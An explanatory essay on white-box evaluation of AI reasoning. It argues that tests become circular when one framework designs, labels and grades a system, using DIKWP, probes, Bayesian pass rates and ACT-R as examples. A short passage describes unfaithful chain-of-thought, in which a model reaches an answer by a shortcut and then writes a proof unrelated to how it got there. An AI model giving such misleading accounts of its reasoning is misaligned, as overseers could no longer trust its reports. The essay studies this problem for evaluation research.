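# White-box evaluation of AI reasoning and the problem of circular standards

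## What white-box evaluation measures and when it becomes circular

White-box evaluation assesses an AI system by examining its internal states, its computations, or the intermediate steps it records on the way to an answer. Black-box evaluation uses only inputs and outputs. Most tests of AI systems are black-box tests, in which an evaluator asks the system a question and marks the answer right or wrong. White-box evaluators also want to assess how the system reached its answer.

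White-box evaluators need a framework, which is a theory or scheme that specifies the stages between question and answer and what each stage should do. It might be a theory of human cognition, a proposed algorithm, or just a list of named reasoning steps. Using a framework is reasonable, but the evaluation becomes circular when evaluators also rely on it to decide whether a system really has those stages and whether the stages are any good. A claim tested this way can hardly fail, so a pass is very weak evidence for it. To avoid circularity, evaluators need an independent standard, meaning a basis for judging a stage that could contradict the framework. Examples include the actual position of the pieces on a board, a cause that the experimenters planted, and a proof checker.

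### Looking inside the box

AI researchers use "white-box" in at least two ways. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) uses it to mean predicting a system's performance by inspecting its program or analysing its algorithm. For example, someone can analyse the algorithm of a noughts-and-crosses program and prove that the program never loses, without watching it play. This kind of evaluation was already becoming rare when Hernández-Orallo wrote. AI systems were using more techniques and more randomness, so nobody could predict their behaviour from the code, and evaluators had switched to measuring the behaviour instead.

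*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box evaluation by what the auditor can access. An auditor with white-box access can see a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input) and its gradients (how much its output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly), and can also train the model further. An auditor with grey-box access has only part of this. "Outside-the-box" access covers things around the model, such as its training data and documentation.

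An auditor can have every weight of a large language model and still not know what the weights mean. This is why people call the model itself a "black box", or opaque, as Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*. So an evaluation can be white-box while the system stays opaque. This is true of most work on modern networks, where researchers have all the numbers but need an outside framework to interpret them.

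Casper and colleagues give several reasons to use white-box evaluation. A system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so black-box testers rely on hunches about which ones matter. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. And a developer who knows the tests can patch the behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

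A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes gets the right answer by an invalid method, and a teacher who checks only the answer won't notice.

*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) uses M(*o*) for the set of mechanisms that could have produced an output *o*. The evaluator sees *o* but not which member of M(*o*) produced it. One mechanism might break the problem into parts and apply a rule to each. Another might match the question to a near-copy in the training data, and another might pick up on the format of a multiple-choice question. An extreme case is the philosopher Ned Block's lookup table, an imaginary system with a stored reply for every possible input, whose behaviour could pass for intelligent although it does no reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025) uses the term "reasoning zombie" for any system that behaves like a reasoner but has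 no valid reasoning process underneath.

Konigsberg's claim that no improvement in benchmarks could ever lift this limit seems too strong, given the essay's own examples. In a 2023 experiment, Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school arithmetic problems, and the scores of the language models of that time fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. In 1971, Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object turned to different angles. Response times rose linearly, by about one second for every 60 degrees, as if people were turning the object in their heads. Both experiments recorded only stimuli and responses, yet they gave evidence against some mechanisms and for others. Well-designed black-box tests can therefore shrink M(*o*) considerably, but they can't shrink it to one member, because a big enough lookup table would contain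 the altered questions too. They are also poor at locating the step that went wrong. White-box evidence can shrink the set further, though it can mislead people in its own ways.

### Modules, activation patterns and written steps

An intermediate stage is anything between input and answer that someone claims does part of the reasoning. People use the term for three different kinds of object, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

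A designed module is a part that engineers built into the system, such as a memory store or a plan checker. Anyone can confirm that it exists by reading the code, without an experiment, but it may not do what its name suggests. For example, a function named "verify_plan" may return "OK" for every plan it receives.

A pattern of activations is a regularity in the numbers inside a trained network. It comes from training rather than an engineer's design, so researchers have to search for it. A pattern they report might be an artefact of the search, or it might be real but play no part in the network's answer.

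A written step is a line in a chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its final answer. A step may be unsound, or it may be sound but lack faithfulness, meaning that it had nothing to do with how the model arrived at the answer. For example, a model could settle on an answer by a shortcut and then write a flawless proof of it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) deals with soundness, and advises evaluators to rely on mechanical checks where they can (redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker, replaying an agent's tool calls) instead of judging whether a step looks plausible. Such checks are good independent standards for soundness, but they don't test faithfulness, which *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026) treats as a fundamental difficulty for anyone who evaluates AI reasoning through its written traces. Konigsberg goes further and counts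 the chain of thought as output behaviour. That is correct under the access definition, because a person who reads only the text has seen nothing inside the model.

### Activations, probes, interventions and baselines

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives to produce new ones, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. In a large language model, every layer has a list of activations for each word or word fragment. These lists are often thousands of numbers long, and the numbers are not labeled.

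A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some chosen property from the activations. The usual one is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the list **h** by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)).

Researchers train the probe by adjusting the weights **w** and the constant until the probabilities fit a set of examples whose correct labels they already know. The probe can learn only the distinction those labels mark, so it matters where the labels come from.

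*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gave language models worked solutions to judge and trained a logistic regression on their activations to predict whether the reasoning was valid. The researchers trained this probe only on cases where the model's verdict was correct, then tested it on held-out solutions that reached valid answers by invalid reasoning. As the model worked through its chain of thought, the probe's output shifted toward "valid," in line with the answer. The researchers concluded that a valid answer can override a model's internal recognition of bad reasoning. That may be right, but the training cases allow another explanation. Although the labels were independent of the model, they always matched its verdict in those cases, so the probe may have learned to predict the model's coming verdict instead of the validity of the reasoning.

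Even a probe that reads the right property shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers erase or replace some activations and see whether the output changes in the way their hypothesis predicts. A good intervention has a selective effect, changing the predicted behavior while leaving other behavior mostly intact. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an example of this reasoning from psychology. It cites Porteus's finding that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests, from which he argued that the maze test was the better measure of planning. If the patients had done worse on every test, the result would not have been evidence about planning in particular. Similarly, if scrambling a layer degrades everything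 a network does, the result is not evidence that the network uses the specific information the probe found.

A baseline is a comparison case that lacks the claimed stage, so a sound test should fail on it. A common baseline is an untrained network with the same wiring as the trained one but random weights. If a probe detects the stage about as well in the untrained network as in the trained one, its success comes from the input or from the probe itself. Baselines are especially important because a researcher can match practically any algorithm to any network if there are no limits on how their parts may correspond.

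### Four jobs for one framework

Suppose a psychologist holds that all good reasoning passes through three stages: recalling, weighing and concluding. This theory can enter an evaluation at four points. Engineers can use it to design a system, with one module for each stage. Researchers can use it to name what they find, calling one internal event "recalling" and another "weighing". Evaluators can use it to interpret a particular run, when they need a rule for deciding whether weighing took place. They can also use it as the standard for a pass, counting a run as sound if all three stages occurred in the proper order.

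When a theory does only one of these jobs, the result is ordinary theory-dependence, which no measurement escapes. Suppose the theory only guided the design. The engineers then test the system on logic problems with a proof checker, and if removing the weighing module doesn't change the score, that is evidence against the need for weighing. Now suppose the theory only supplied the names. Calling a pattern of activations "weighing" predicts that disrupting it will impair comparisons but not recall, and a test could show that this prediction is false.

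A theory may also supply only the standard, which is then used to grade systems that other people built with other ideas in mind. Many of those systems will fail, so the test isn't trivial, but its results will interest only people who accept the standard. Lawrence and Maasch propose one such standard explicitly. They define reasoning as the exact application of rules and call a process valid when it applies its rules exactly, whatever led it to choose them. They want researchers to define reasoning before measuring it, which at least lets critics see what to reject. A critic who rejects the definition need not accept the measurement. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about psychological tests, arguing that a user who doesn't share the test author's theory has to validate the test again on the user's own terms.

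Suppose the theory now fills all four roles. The engineers build a weighing module. The log prints "weighing" whenever the module runs, the evaluator's rule counts that line as an instance of weighing, and the run passes because weighing occurred. The evaluation would still catch a crash or a module that somebody forgot to connect, so it is a fair test of whether the software matches its design. It can't test whether the module weighs anything, since a module that shuffled its input at random would print the same line. It also can't test whether good reasoning consists of these three stages, because nothing that could have happened in the run would have counted against the theory. If no perturbation, failure of transfer or finding about a system's mechanism could count against the claim that it "reasons", Konigsberg calls that claim a stipulated definition disguised as an empirical result.

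A theory can do anywhere from one to four of these jobs, and some carry a greater risk of circularity than others. Even when the theory guides the design, the naming and the reading, an independent standard can keep the evaluation from being circular. A proof checker, for example, will reject a bad proof whatever anyone calls the steps. Changing only the names doesn't help. The shared source also doesn't have to be a theory. Konigsberg points to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and training pushes the model toward the replies they prefer. If people prefer replies that look thoughtful, and evaluators then credit the model with thought because its replies look thoughtful, the same preference has influenced both the training and the evaluation.

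### How much a pass is worth

Probability makes the cost of circularity easy to see. Suppose an evaluator is undecided about whether a system has a certain stage and puts the chance at 50%. The system passes a test. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(stage | pass) = P(pass | stage) × P(stage) / [P(pass | stage) × P(stage) + P(pass | no stage) × P(no stage)].

If 95% of systems with the stage pass a test, and 90% of systems without it also pass, a pass raises the evaluator's probability that a system has the stage from 50% to only 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. If the pass rates are 90% and 10%, a pass raises it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The second test is more informative, even though fewer systems with the stage pass it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. That ratio is 9 for the second test and about 1.06 for the first. A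 report that "95% of systems with the stage passed" gives only one of the two rates, so readers can't calculate the ratio.

Running many weak tests is a slow way to make up for their weakness. It would take 41 passes in a row on the weak test to match a single pass on the strong one, and that assumes the tests' errors are independent, which is probably false for tests written from the same framework.

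Failing the weak test is more informative than passing it, and lowers the chance that a system has the stage to 33%. But only 5% to 10% of systems fail, and when the framework does all four jobs, none can. The module that weighs and the module that shuffles then pass equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evaluator's estimate stays at 50% after any number of passes.

In practice, evaluators have to use baselines to measure the pass rate of systems without the stage. If 95% of systems with the stage pass, the probability that a passing system has the stage could be 51% or 95%, depending on whether 90% or 5% of systems without it also pass. The choice of baseline matters too, because a test may reject nine in ten untrained networks but pass nearly every trained network that gets its answers from memory. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues for rejecting any benchmark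 that a system without the target mechanism can pass. Taken literally, this rule would also reject the 90/10 test, which is useful by ordinary standards, but it is right to check whether systems without the mechanism can pass.

### The same trouble in physics and psychology

Scientists faced this problem long before AI evaluation. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and other physicists built detectors and disagreed. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute and, in *Changing Order* (1985), called the problem the experimenter's regress. To know whether a detector worked, the physicists had to know whether it gave the right result. The right result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins argued that measurements alone could not break the circle, and that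 physicists settled the dispute by judging whose experiments were competent.

The natural reply is to calibrate the detector by checking whether it registers a pulse of known size. Collins objected that calibration assumes the artificial pulse resembles the unknown signal closely enough for success with one to carry over to the other. The same objection applies to any AI experiment in which researchers plant a cause and then check whether their method finds it. Such experiments can still be informative, but someone has to argue that the planted cause is sufficiently similar to the unknown causes the method is meant to find.

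Checking that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) describes how Victor Regnault made progress despite this circularity in the 1840s, without a settled theory of heat. Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. He assumed little more than that a thing has one temperature at a time. Such agreement doesn't prove that a type of thermometer is accurate, since all thermometers of that type could share the same error, but it is a test that a type can fail, as mercury thermometers did.

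Cronbach and Meehl also used the thermometer as an example of legitimate bootstrapping, in which a rough standard helps establish a better one. People first judged temperature by touch. The mercury column roughly agreed with touch, gave different observers similar readings, and made other regularities clearer, such as samples of one material melting at nearly the same reading. Later the kinetic theory explained why it worked, and by then touch hardly mattered as a criterion. They thought intelligence testing had developed the same way. Binet's scale won acceptance because its scores agreed with teachers' judgements, and psychologists would have dropped it otherwise, but by the 1950s they trusted the score more than the teacher. A standard can therefore start out poor and still be useful, as long as it can rule something out at the time.

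"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) popularized the term construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the property it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when a property such as anxiety or rigidity has no perfect measure, another measure shouldn't be treated as if it were one. Suppose a psychologist validates a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter, which is no better a sample of rigidity than the drawing. A standard therefore needs to be a good measure of the property as well as independent of the test.

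Cronbach and Meehl offered a "nomological network" in place of a perfect measure. This is a web of laws that tie the property to other properties and, at some points, to things people can observe. The network yields predictions that can fail. "Rationalization is not construct validation", they wrote, and nobody may maintain a claim despite repeated negative results. But when a prediction fails, the investigator has some freedom to choose which part of the network to change, so a determined defender can protect a claim for quite a while by blaming other parts. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

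Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into something a researcher can calculate. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates all the measures with one another. Convergent evidence requires that measures of one trait by different methods agree. Discriminant evidence requires that they agree more than measures of different traits do, even when those different traits are measured by the same method. Many tests failed this requirement. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test, which suggests that the ratings mostly reflected how classmates rate one another.

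White-box evaluation can become circular when one framework is used to score every stage of reasoning, much as when the same classmates rate every trait. An evaluator who scores recalling, weighing and concluding with one rubric will probably find that the three scores correlate, and may take this as confirmation of the theory. Campbell and Fiske would want another method, as unlike the rubric as possible. They regarded independence as a matter of degree and didn't require it to be perfect. In practice, they thought, the most anyone could hope for was some agreement specific to the trait, beyond what the methods share.

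In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this analysis to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks for technical reasons, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks labelled "reasoning" ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and one labelled "knowledge" did. They also tested how much better they could predict a model's answers to individual questions by giving it a separate ability score for each benchmark in a pair instead of one score for both. On their measure of predictive accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, the gain averaged 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. On this evidence, benchmarks with the two labels don't measure two different things.

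Desai and colleagues also found method effects. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similarity in the rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they sorted formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity. The reasoning and knowledge result comes with a reservation, because the analysis didn't remove the effect of general ability. If some models are better at everything, the rankings will look alike on any two tests, even tests that measure separate skills.

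## DIKWP: one framework that designs systems and grades them

Yucong Duan, a computer scientist at Hainan University in China, developed DIKWP, a model that divides cognition into data, information, knowledge, wisdom and purpose. The first four elements come from the DIKW hierarchy, an older scheme in knowledge management, and Duan added purpose. He and his co-authors use the five elements to design AI systems, to label what happens inside them, and to judge what counts as good reasoning or even as consciousness. Across their papers, DIKWP has all four of the roles that make an evaluation circular, though some of the papers also use outside standards.

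The definitions of the five elements vary. Guo and Duan (2026), in *Bridging Cognitive and Expression Spaces in Creative AI*, describe data as raw facts or sensory inputs, information as data in context, knowledge as rules and models, wisdom as higher-order insight such as ethical understanding, and purpose as the goal behind a decision. Mei and Duan (2025), in *Bidirectional Semantic Communication Between Humans and Machines*, are more formal. For them, data are items that share a value of some attribute, as a red ball, a red car and a red flower do:

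D = {d in U : f(d) = the same value},

where U is the set of all items and f reads off the attribute. Information consists of pairs of items that differ in some way. Knowledge is a network of information that covers everything needed to understand a concept. Wisdom is H(information), where H is a human decision function that picks out the differences that matter for some ethical or practical aim. Purpose is an input and a desired output, with a function that turns one into the other.

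Duan's *DIKWP Labelling and Reasoning Mechanism for Assessing Consciousness in Non-Human Species* uses a third definition of wisdom, the effective use of knowledge in new or complex situations. A burglar who works out how to open an unfamiliar lock has wisdom in this sense, but probably not in the sense that involves ethical understanding. If evaluators can choose between these definitions after seeing how a system behaves, they will find wisdom in almost any system.

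### Twenty-five operations and a loop

Guo and Duan propose a system built around a large language model. It keeps a list for each of the five elements and works by turning items of one type into items of another type or the same type, which gives 25 kinds of operation. A data-to-information operation might compare a temperature reading with the normal range, and a purpose-to-data operation might work out which measurements a goal requires.

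Each type of operation comes with suggestions from TRIZ, a method of inventing developed by the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller and his colleagues. TRIZ has 40 "inventive principles", such as segmentation and feedback. Guo and Duan's table lists eight of them for data-to-data operations and only one for purpose-to-information. Some principles come from physical engineering and need reinterpreting. "Thermal expansion" becomes loosening or tightening a constraint, and "accelerated oxidation" becomes retiring outdated goals faster.

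Guo and Duan acknowledge that this mapping is loose. They assign a principle to an operation if the principle could plausibly do the job, and they call the mapping a heuristic for designers, with no proof that it is complete or the best available. They also explain that "coverage" of all 25 types means covering every pair of labels, which doesn't prove that the system covers every way people reason. This qualification matters because any five labels make 25 pairs, whether or not they describe anything real.

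The system would run in a loop. A parser sorts the user's question into the five lists. The system then looks for what Duan calls "3-No" problems, where the material is incomplete, inconsistent or imprecise. A request for a vegan recipe with chicken, for example, is inconsistent. The system tries several possible fixes and passes each result to a "semantic verifier", which accepts or rejects it. A "purpose controller" scores the accepted results against a written specification of the goal, and the system keeps the best one. The loop ends when a result meets the controller's standard, the budget runs out or no result passes. A language model then writes up the answer.

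The controller uses the same specification to steer the reasoning and to score it. If the specification misstates what the user wants, the system will pursue the wrong goal and give itself a high score for reaching it. Only someone who knows what the user wanted could catch the mistake.

### What the semantic verifier can catch

The verifier enforces three rules, which Guo and Duan call axioms. They differ a lot in how easily a system could break them.

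The existence axiom requires every expression to have a meaning in the system and every concept to have a name. But the parser may assign an expression the meaning "unknown", so even a nonsense word can satisfy the rule.

The uniqueness axiom requires each expression to have one meaning in a given context. It includes a round-trip check, in which the system puts a concept into words, reads the words back and must recover the same concept. A system fails if it writes "bank" for a financial institution and reads it back as a riverbank. The check is weaker if one language model does both the writing and the reading, since it may make the same mistake in both directions.

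The transitivity axiom concerns chains of operations. Going from data to information and then to knowledge must give the same result as going from data to knowledge directly:

canon(T_IK(T_DI(*r*))) = canon(T_DK(*r*)).

Here *r* is the starting item, T_DI is the data-to-information operation (and likewise for the others), and "canon" puts results into a standard form so they can be compared. If engineers build the direct route separately, the two results may differ and the check can fail. But Guo and Duan also allow the direct route to be defined as the two steps in sequence. Both sides of the equation are then identical, so the system passes by definition.

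Guo and Duan sketch a proof that every state the verifier accepts satisfies the axioms. The proof is short because the verifier is built to reject every state that doesn't. This is a respectable way to build software, called design by contract. It ensures that the records are well formed but not that they are true, and Guo and Duan don't claim otherwise. Suppose a system records that a child has a fever, that every fever means a bacterial infection, and that the child therefore needs antibiotics. The second statement is false, yet the whole chain can satisfy all three axioms. Guo and Duan also want the system to check draft answers against a database of facts, which could catch the error if the database covers fevers. The database would be an independent standard for the facts, but it couldn't be used to check whether the step labelled "wisdom" involved any wisdom.

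In a section labelled an evaluation protocol, the paper compares a standard language model with the proposed system under six headings, including reasoning process, context and purpose, and transparency. It gives no datasets, baselines or metrics. The proposed system does better under every heading, mostly because the headings describe features that its designers gave it, such as an explicit purpose module. Guo and Duan write in their conclusion that they have no deployed prototype or benchmark results, that the benefits are hypotheses, and that quantitative tests are future work. The paper is therefore best read as a design proposal.

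### The tests that Duan and his colleagues ran

Mei and Duan ran tests on a system they call DIKWP-AC (AC stands for "artificial consciousness"). The first compared GPT-4, a doctor and DIKWP-AC on the case of a child with a sore throat and fever. They wrote out each one's reasoning as a chain of nodes and counted the nodes. They assumed that a doctor passes through at least six nodes and that every node takes one second. The "response times" of at least six seconds for the doctor and 19 seconds for DIKWP-AC are therefore just the node counts expressed in seconds.

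Mei and Duan then left gaps in the chains. They report that GPT-4 and the doctor could no longer give a usable answer, while DIKWP-AC still recommended amoxicillin and ibuprofen. In the printed chains, the gaps don't seem equally damaging. GPT-4's chain has a blank where the prescription had been. DIKWP-AC's chain has a blank in one statement of the rule linking tonsillitis to antibiotics, but the same rule appears in full a few steps later. Prescribing an antibiotic with key information missing is also not obviously better than declining to prescribe.

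Their second set of tests is better. Mei and Duan collected 1,345 consultation records from a hospital's paediatric department and had seven language models analyse the misunderstandings in them. Five experts agreed on a reference chain of reasoning, with steps such as recognising intentions, finding the points in dispute and analysing their causes. Mei and Duan scored the models' reasoning against it with BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. They report that DIKWP-AC did especially well, above all with two of the models. They also had GPT-4 compare the outputs in pairs. It rated DIKWP-AC's output clearer in 70.2% of comparisons with the unaided models and 60.3% of comparisons with chain-of-thought prompting. Human experts still did better than DIKWP-AC.

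DIKWP-AC could have lost these comparisons, so they aren't circular in the way the semantic verifier is. But they tested the output text, and they can't show that the five elements caused the gain. A long, structured prompt may help a model whatever its stages are called. To find out, Mei and Duan would have needed a control prompt of similar length and structure with five other stages, or with the DIKWP stages in scrambled order.

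Duan's work on animals goes furthest in using DIKWP as the standard. In one of his two cases, octopuses avoided a chamber they associated with pain. Duan labels the learned association "knowledge", the choice of chamber "wisdom" and the drive to avoid pain "purpose", and takes the sequence as a sign of conscious thought. The same labels would fit a simple learning program that lowers its rating of a chamber after each penalty and then enters the chamber with the higher rating, but few people would call that program conscious. His other case is stronger, because crows' brain activity in a colour task matched what they reported seeing more closely than it matched what was on the screen. That finding may well bear on consciousness, but the crow researchers made it before anyone applied the labels. Duan also recommends experiments that isolate each element, along with pilot studies and replication,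 which could make it possible to test predictions based on the labels.

Duan is also associated with a 2025 "white-box DIKWP" test of language models. Searches in English and Chinese didn't find the test itself, so its questions, scoring and results remain unknown. It is also unclear whether the test reads models' internal states or sorts their answers under stage labels. A catalogue lists a related work on the mathematical ability of large models, Duan, Gong and Tang (2025), *基于 DIKWP 语义数学的大模型数学能力 元分析与评测*, but the entry doesn't resolve this. The case for circularity here rests on the published papers.

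### Kalaitzidis's audit

Kalaitzidis proposes a way to check whether an evaluation fits the claim it is supposed to test. The auditor first specifies the capability claimed for a system, then identifies the theoretical assumptions behind the claim, and then works out what those assumptions require of the system and its surroundings. Finally, the auditor asks whether the proposed test could distinguish a system that meets these requirements from one that gets the same score some other way.

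Kalaitzidis names five ways to fail at the last step:

- **Proxy substitution:** the test measures success at a stand-in task, which a system can achieve by exploiting statistical patterns.
- **Architectural indistinguishability:** the score is the same for a design that has the mechanism and one that couldn't have it.
- **Context blindness:** the test never varies the setting, so skill at one family of tasks looks like general competence.
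- **Criterion leakage:** the system matches a human number, such as learning speed, and evaluators assume that it matches the human process too.
- **Approximation ceiling:** every test condition falls within what the designers planned for, so nobody sees where the system breaks down.

The first, second and fourth overlap heavily, since each describes a score that doesn't reveal the mechanism.

He applied the audit to *Why AI Systems Don't Learn and What to Do About It*, a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn on their own after deployment. In their design, System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M decides when to use each. They suggest testing the whole system by comparing how many trials it and people need to learn a new task, and by counting how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language.

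Kalaitzidis says the proposal draws on traditions that require more than this. Cybernetics, for example, treats learning as continuous correction, in which a system acts on its environment and the environment's response changes what the system does next. Counting trials can't detect this loop. A system whose weights never change might learn a new task in as few trials as a person because it had seen millions of similar tasks in training. Kalaitzidis argues that the tests come from a different theory, which equates learning with better scores on data resembling the training data.

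If Kalaitzidis is right, Dupoux and colleagues' tests are too far removed from their theory to detect what it requires. DIKWP has almost the opposite problem, because Guo and Duan's checks follow their theory so closely that a system can pass some of them by definition.

The audit is open to doubt because it is a reading of a proposal, and nobody built a system that passed the tests without the mechanism. Dupoux and colleagues could also reply that they borrowed ideas from these traditions without accepting everything in them. Kalaitzidis himself says the traditions deny that competence can be separated from its context and carried elsewhere, as autonomous learning requires. If so, accepting the traditions in full would undermine the claim before anyone tested it.

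Kalaitzidis's replacement tests have gaps too. He suggests cutting the feedback to see whether the system stops adapting. But a language model with fixed weights can read an error message and correct its next answer, and it will do worse if the messages stop. It would pass this test on its own, even though it lacks real feedback coupling by his standards. He calls sensitivity to the cut necessary evidence, which leaves room for further tests, but his rule against benchmarks that the wrong kind of system can pass also applies to this test.

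### The four steps applied to wisdom

Kalaitzidis's audit is still useful for DIKWP. The wisdom stage is a good place to try it because Guo and Duan make a fairly specific claim about that stage. They write that it weighs intermediate conclusions against values such as safety and fairness, and that this is more robust than filtering the finished answer.

That claim is the first step. The second is to identify the assumptions behind it. There are at least two: that judging values is a separate operation from applying knowledge, and that judging them early works better than judging them late. The third step is to work out what a system would need for the claim to be true. The wisdom module's output would have to depend on the values as well as the facts, so changing a safety rule while keeping the facts fixed should change its verdict. Later stages would also have to use that verdict.

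The existing checks fail the fourth step. A module that always returned "this plan is acceptable" could satisfy all three axioms. The sentence has a meaning and a name, and the system can define the steps that produced it as the direct route to it. In Kalaitzidis's terms, this is closest to proxy substitution, because well-formed records stand in for good judgement.

A better test might ask the system to shorten a clinic's waiting times when the fastest schedule leaves no time to check patients for allergies. People outside the project would write many such cases and decide beforehand which schedules are acceptable. The researchers would then run four versions of the system: the full version, one whose wisdom module always returns the same sentence, one that applies the same values only to the finished schedule, and one that replaces the module with an equally long step called "review".

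If the version with the fixed sentence does as well as the full system, the wisdom module isn't contributing. If the late filter does as well, Guo and Duan are wrong that early judgement is more robust. If the "review" step does as well, extra checking helps but there is no reason to call it wisdom.

### Does the audit remove the circularity?

The audit removes some of the circularity. A system can no longer pass just because its log contains the word "wisdom", and the audit could find that the module doesn't do what Guo and Duan say it does.

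But the audit still takes its definition of wisdom from the theory. Someone who thinks wisdom includes knowing when to break a rule would object to that definition, whatever the result of the clinic test. An auditor who started from Duan's definition, the use of knowledge in new situations, would derive a different test, which a ruthless but resourceful system could pass. So part of the circularity moves from the scoring to the auditor's reading of the theory. Kalaitzidis expects independent auditors to reach comparable requirements and regards any disagreement as a finding in itself. His paper contains one audit by one person, so it provides no evidence about how often auditors would agree.

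Kalaitzidis offers a way out of this circularity. He says people should reject his own method if ordinary benchmarks predict relevant behaviour in new conditions at least as well as the tests it produces. The same condition would work for DIKWP. Researchers could score a set of systems on the wisdom test and on an ordinary safety benchmark, then see which score better predicts how often each system gives dangerous advice on new medical cases. Physicians with no stake in DIKWP could decide which advice was dangerous, so that the standard would not come from the theory itself. If the wisdom score predicted no better than the benchmark, that would count against the theory.

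### The case for explicit stages

Explicit stages have advantages even if the labels are arbitrary. Guo and Duan's system would record every operation, with its type, the principle behind it, the context and the time, and the verifier would report which item broke which rule. A doctor who disagreed with an answer could find the recorded inference from a symptom to a bacterial infection and object to it. That is much harder when a language model gives only a final answer.

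Separate modules also make interventions easy. In a system like Guo and Duan's, researchers could change one entry in the knowledge list and see whether the answer changes as it should. They could also shuffle the table of inventive principles and check whether performance drops. Guo and Duan want the log to support similar experiments later, in which researchers remove parts of the system.

These advantages depend on the answer being based on the record. Guo and Duan allow engineers to build each module by prompting a language model, in which case the reasoning within the module is as opaque as before. The model that writes the final answer could also rely on its training instead of the lists. Editing entries and checking whether the answer changes would expose this, so it is the first experiment to run on a prototype.

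### Purpose or practice

Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who are outside Duan's group, published a DIKWP framework for sustainable manufacturing in 2026. Guo and Duan cite it as a sign that others are adopting the approach. In this framework, however, the P stands for "Practice", a stage that carries out a plan and feeds the results back. The framework therefore also shows how loosely the fifth element is defined, since a goal is quite different from carrying out a plan.

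The two groups may want different things from the model, one for AI reasoning and the other for factories, in which case there is no dispute to settle. If both are describing the same system, though, researchers could test for each element. Purpose should affect the earliest stages, so changing the goal while keeping the input fixed should change which facts the system picks out. Practice should matter only after the system has acted, so blocking the results of its actions should leave the first attempt unchanged and make later ones worse. If each intervention had its predicted effect, the system would have both elements and the model would need six in total. If neither had any effect, the model would need only four.

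Such experiments would settle what one machine contains, but DIKWP is also supposed to describe human cognition, and evidence for that has to come from people. Guo and Duan name ACT-R as one of their precedents. Researchers have compared the stages of that theory with brain scans, but Guo and Duan report no comparable test of DIKWP's five elements.

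## ACT-R: a theory's stages checked against brain scans

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a theory of human cognition that also runs as a computer program. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it with colleagues. Researchers have used it to simulate people solving algebra problems, driving while talking on the phone and controlling air traffic. Like DIKWP, it divides thinking into named parts. But Anderson's group also used those parts to predict brain measurements, which can contradict the theory.

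The parts are modules, each with one job, such as seeing, remembering or moving the hands. A central set of if-then rules, called production rules, coordinates them. *Activity in the fronto-parietal network indicates numerical inductive reasoning beyond calculation* compares ACT-R to the mind's hardware, and the model of a particular task to software. When a prediction fails, a researcher can therefore attribute the failure to the task model and keep ACT-R.

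### One equation through the modules

Suppose a student solves 4x + 3 = 11 mentally and presses the "2" key. A simplified ACT-R model might go through these steps:

| Step | Module | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read "4x", "+ 3" and "= 11" | Visual | 3 × 85 ms |
| Recall that 11 − 3 = 8 | Retrieval | about 265 ms |
| Change the equation to 4x = 8 | Problem representation | 200 ms |
| Recall that 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | Retrieval | about 265 ms |
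| Change the equation to x = 2 | Problem representation | 200 ms |
| Press the key | Manual | 210 ms |
| Keep track of which step comes next | Goal | no extra time |
| Start each of the eight actions above | Production rules | 8 × 50 ms |

If nothing overlaps, the whole process takes about 1.8 seconds. *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (Anderson, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives most of the times in the table for a memory task, so the table is an illustration, not a published model of this equation.

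The retrieval time is the least certain entry. In ACT-R it depends on a memory's activation, *A*, which rises with practice:

t = F · e^(−*A*).

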